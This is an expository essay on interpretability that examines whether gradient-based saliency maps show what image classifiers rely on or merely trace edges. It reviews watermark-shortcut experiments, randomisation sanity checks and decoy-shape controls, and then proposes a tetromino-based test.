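Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, show how edges can get into a gradient map without any learning. Their example is a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Nine windows contain any given pixel, and the slope of the output at that pixel is

slope = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₉w₉.

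Here w_k is the filter's weight for the pixel in window k, and a_k is 1 if the window's response is positive and 0 otherwise. In a uniform area, all nine windows have the same response, so the slope is the same at every pixel. Near an edge, some windows are active and others are not, which changes the slope even if the weights are random.

Multiplying by the image has a similar effect. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation all approximate the slope at each pixel times the pixel's value. If the slopes were random numbers of the same typical size everywhere, a pixel's average absolute score would be proportional to its brightness, and the map for a RIGID image would have about the same IMA as the image itself. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found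 that this multiplication carries the image's structure into the map, which makes maps look similar whatever the network's weights.

### The watermark study

In a well-known case from 2019, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in images from a horse-or-car classification task. The watermark was more common in one class, and the researchers concluded from the map that the network was using it as a shortcut. In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark and colleagues tested this reasoning by changing how a watermark related to the image's class during training.

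They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels. The watermark was a light, translucent logo with lettering near the top of the image. They made three versions of the dataset:

- In the class-related version, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had the watermark.
- In the class-neutral version, half of each class had it.
- In the third version, no image had it.

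They trained convolutional networks on each version, using five random divisions of the data and five random starting points. The table shows how well the networks ranked dogs above cats, as measured by AUC.

| Watermark in training | Class-related test images | Class-neutral test images | Test images without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-related | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Class-neutral | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
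| Absent | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first row shows that the networks learned the shortcut when it was available, because they did much worse once the watermark stopped indicating the class.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to each test image, with and without the watermark. For cat images, the table gives the importance of the watermark's area as a multiple of the average across the image, first with the watermark and then without it.

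| Method | Class-related in training | Class-neutral in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 / 1.06 | 1.36 / 1.08 | 1.82 / 1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 / 1.11 | 1.72 / 1.03 | 2.44 / 1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 / 1.10 | 1.70 / 1.03 | 2.38 / 1.16 |
| Relevance propagation (ε) | 1.97 / 1.17 | 1.76 / 1.08 | 2.32 / 1.19 |
| Relevance propagation (αβ) | 2.11 / 1.01 | 1.77 / 0.99 | 3.18 / 1.13 |
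| Laplace filter | 1.79 / 1.07 | same | same |

Across all three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in this ratio (R²), depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been class-related or class-neutral in training explained only 2 to 3 percent. This difference was in the expected direction and statistically clear, but far too small to tell from a map whether the network had learned a shortcut.

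Training explained more of the variation, 8 to 31 percent, when the comparison included networks that had never seen a watermark. But the maps for those networks gave the watermark the most importance, even though the networks could not have learned it as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues conclude that salience influences the maps most, and that novelty and class information may also contribute.

A network that has learned the shortcut uses the watermark's presence as evidence for a dog and its absence as evidence for a cat. Since the watermark's position is fixed, a map of informative pixels should highlight that position in both cases. Integrated gradients gave it 1.89 times the average importance when the watermark was present, but only 1.11 times when it was absent.

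In a supplementary experiment, Clark and colleagues placed the watermark at a random position in each image, which is closer to the RIGID task. When the watermark is missing, a map then has no particular place to highlight. The networks again learned the shortcut, with an AUC of 0.918 on class-related images and 0.793 on class-neutral ones. The importance of the watermarked area followed much the same pattern as before, including for networks trained on class-neutral watermarks or no watermarks. The main result therefore does not depend on a fixed watermark position.

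Another experiment reversed the coding of brightness, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but Gradient SHAP and the ε form of relevance propagation now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. So did integrated gradients, except for networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and the αβ form still gave the watermark more importance. The changed results probably come from multiplying slopes by pixel values, since white pixels now had values near zero. They may therefore reflect the choice of zero as the reference value more than how much the watermark stands out visually.

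### What the watermark results leave open

A defender of the maps can reply that a bright watermark changes a network's output even if the network never saw one in training, so a faithful map should mark it. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks did fall, from 0.898 to 0.871 on class-neutral images and to 0.847 on class-related ones, where most watermarks are on dogs. The larger drop on the class-related images suggests that the watermark pushed these networks towards "cat".

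This reply is weaker for the networks trained on class-neutral watermarks, whose AUC stayed between 0.886 and 0.892 on all three test sets. Their maps gave the watermark almost as much importance as the maps of networks that used it as a shortcut did. The class-neutral networks might still have used watermark pixels as suppressors, to cancel the watermark where it covered the animal. Ruling this out would require comparing each network's output on the same image with and without the watermark, but the study reports accuracy over whole test sets.

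Another objection is that Clark and colleagues used absolute values. Suppose two watermark pixels have scores of +3 and +3 in one network and +3 and −3 in another. The absolute scores add up to 6 in both networks, but the signed scores add up to 6 in the first and 0 in the second. In the first network, both pixels count as evidence for the same class, while in the second their contributions cancel. Signed totals might therefore have separated the shortcut from the class-neutral watermark, and the published results do not rule this out. The same objection applies to the RIGID scores, which also use absolute values.

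The study also tested only five methods, with their default settings, on one type of convolutional network, and left out plain gradients, LIME and PatternLocal. Because the five methods agreed, the result is less likely to be peculiar to one of them, but they disagreed in a second study, in which Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the methods gave the lightness values more importance in brighter images, however the network had been trained. Deconvolution responded to both darkening and brightening, but only when lightness had been related to the class in training, as a map of what the network learned should.

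### Maps that favour the digit without showing reliance on it

In *ConwayNet* (November 2026), Cohen and Gilmore compared gradient maps with a direct test of which pixels a network needs. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with and without an added rule inspired by the Game of Life, a simulation in which each cell of a grid turns on or off depending on its neighbours. The rule, which training cannot change, adjusts each layer's output according to that layer's input.

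To test reliance on the digit, they replaced its pixels with random noise and measured the accuracy, then did the same with an equal number of background pixels. The second column shows how much larger the typical slope was on the digit than off it.

| Network | Slope on digit / off digit | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, digit noised | Accuracy, background noised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, with rule | 5 | 96.5% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
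| Fully connected, plain | 2 | 98.4% | 94.4% | 96.9% |
| Convolutional, with rule | 13 | 98.8% | 60.5% | 96.3% |
| Convolutional, plain | 3 | 99.0% | 74.4% | 67.0% |

In the fully connected network with the rule, the maps were clearly stronger on the digit than in the background, but noise in the background reduced the network's accuracy more than noise on the digit did. Cohen and Gilmore traced this pattern in the maps to the rule. The gradient can reach the pixels through the learned weights or through the fixed rule, which is most sensitive near the digit's strokes. When they blocked the path through the rule, the gradient almost vanished. The maps therefore showed the rule's built-in sensitivity rather than what the network mainly relied on.

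The plain convolutional network had the same mismatch: its map favoured the digit, but background noise reduced its accuracy more. Its slopes on the digit were about 12 times the background level before training and 3 times after. Only the convolutional network with the rule passed the test convincingly. Its maps still favoured the digit when Cohen and Gilmore blocked the path through the rule.

This test also has limits, because a network that is sensitive to background pixels may still be recognising the digit. Random specks on a black background can look like pieces of a stroke, and dark pixels beside a stroke help define the digit. The test does show that a gradient, which measures the effect of tiny changes, can be a poor guide to the effect of large ones.

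### Controls that separate detection from edge tracing

Four kinds of control can help distinguish a map that follows the network from one that traces edges:

| Change | Expected from an edge-tracing map | Expected from a map that follows the network |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the network's weights | It stays on the shape | It usually changes |
| Add an equally conspicuous shape unrelated to the class | It marks both shapes | It marks the added shape only if that shape affects the output |
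| Train on the same images with another labelling rule | It stays the same | It changes with what the network uses |
| Remove a shape or part of one | Its earlier scores need not match the change in output | Its earlier scores match the change in output |

Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. The gradient maps changed substantially, while the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible even after they randomised several blocks of layers, although the signed scores soon had no correlation with the original ones. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit, even though these networks had learned nothing that helped them classify new images.

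A map that stays on the shape after randomisation provides little evidence of what the trained network learned, but it does not prove that the method ignores the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a random network and a trained one may produce similar maps for an image with a single object, and that both maps may be correct. RIGID images have this problem.

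Passing the test does not prove much either. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that random noise can get nearly the best possible score, because two unrelated noise maps are very dissimilar. They also show that randomising only the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no change to the layers above can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass unmarked both before and after randomisation. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did poorly on the randomisation test but better than gradients when they blurred the pixels that each map ranked highest. It did badly when Tětková and Hansen blacked out pixels instead, so the choice of replacement may matter.

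Adding a second shape as a decoy addresses the problem of having only one object in the image. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) put a handwritten digit in one half of each image, chosen at random, and a square with two diagonals in the other. Only the digit determined the class. Gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both shapes, while those of networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the image highlighted only the digit.

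Shah and colleagues attribute the false marks to "feature leakage", in which a gradient highlights where the digit appears in other images as well as where it is in this one. They prove that this happens in a simplified version of the task for very wide networks with one hidden layer. The same could happen with a moving T, whose possible locations cover the whole image.

Yona and Greenfeld got a more favourable result by changing the labelling rule. They added rectangles or circles to some images of digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object relevant to each network's task. They found the same with pairs of photographs in random order, where only one of the two determined the label. But they judged the maps by eye, so their results do not show how often the methods fail.

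*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, by Yang and Kim (2019), combines relabelling with removal. They pasted objects from ten classes into scenes from ten classes to make 100,000 images, then trained one network on the object labels and another on the scene labels. Removing the objects reduced the first network's accuracy from 91.1 to 9.7 percent, about chance level, while the second network's rose from 94.0 to 95.5 percent. Objects therefore mattered much more to the first network, and a good attribution method should give them much more importance there. Yang and Kim found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant objects, and that the ranking of methods depended on the measure.

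Removing part of an image can mislead if it creates images unlike any the network has seen. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *FunnyBirds*, reduce this problem by including birds with missing parts in the training set. Their computer-generated birds belong to 50 species that differ in their beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. The researchers delete one part at a time, measure the change in the network's output, and compare it with the importance an explanation gives to that part.

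### A second shape in the T and L task

A decoy for the RIGID images should be as conspicuous as the T and the L. The J and the Z, two other tetrominoes, meet this requirement:

```
T          L          J          Z

# # #      # # #      # # #      # # .
. # .      # . .      . . #      . # #
```

All four shapes have the same area, fit in the same 3 by 2 box and have a perimeter of 10 block sides. The T and the Z each have eight corners, and the L and the J each have six. Each image would contain either a T or an L and, independently, either a J or a Z, at random positions and angles with at least two empty blocks between them. The label would depend only on whether the image contains a T or an L.

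An edge filter would give about half of its importance to each shape. But a score of one half alone does not establish edge tracing, as two simple networks show. Both count pairs of bright blocks a chess knight's move apart. These pairs come in two kinds, which are mirror images and cannot be rotated into each other. The L has one pair of the first kind, the J and the Z each have one of the second, and the T has none.

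| Image | First network: counts only the L's kind | Second network: counts both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| T with J or Z | 0 | 1 |
| L with J or Z | 1 | 2 |

The first network outputs L if its count is above 0.5, and the second if its count is above 1.5. Both are always right on clean images. For an image with an L and a J, multiplying each slope by the pixel's brightness gives a map that puts all the importance on the L for the first network, and one that divides it equally between the L and the J for the second. Both maps are correct.

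Removing the J distinguishes the two cases. The first network still counts one pair and outputs L. The second network's count falls from 2 to 1, so it now outputs T. A map that puts half of its importance on the J is therefore wrong about the first network but accurate about the second.

Relabelling would help less here. If the new label depended on whether the image contains a J or a Z, a network could count pairs of blocks that are two apart in a straight line. The T, the L and the J each have one such pair and the Z has none, so the count would be 2 with a J and 1 with a Z. A correct map of an image with an L and a J would again split the importance equally between the two shapes, though some of the highlighted blocks would be different.

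With trained networks, the test would take three steps:

1. Compute the share of the importance on the two shapes that falls on the T or L.
2. Generate the image again with the same noise but without the J or Z, and record the change in the output.
3. Compare the importance of the J or Z with that change across many images.

If a map gives the J or Z high importance in images where removing it hardly changes the output, that would suggest the map is following salience. Adding images without a J or Z to the training set, as in *FunnyBirds*, would make the altered images familiar to the network and discourage solutions like the second network's, which mislabels an L that appears alone. This would make the test fairer, but the networks might learn a different rule from those trained only on images with two shapes.
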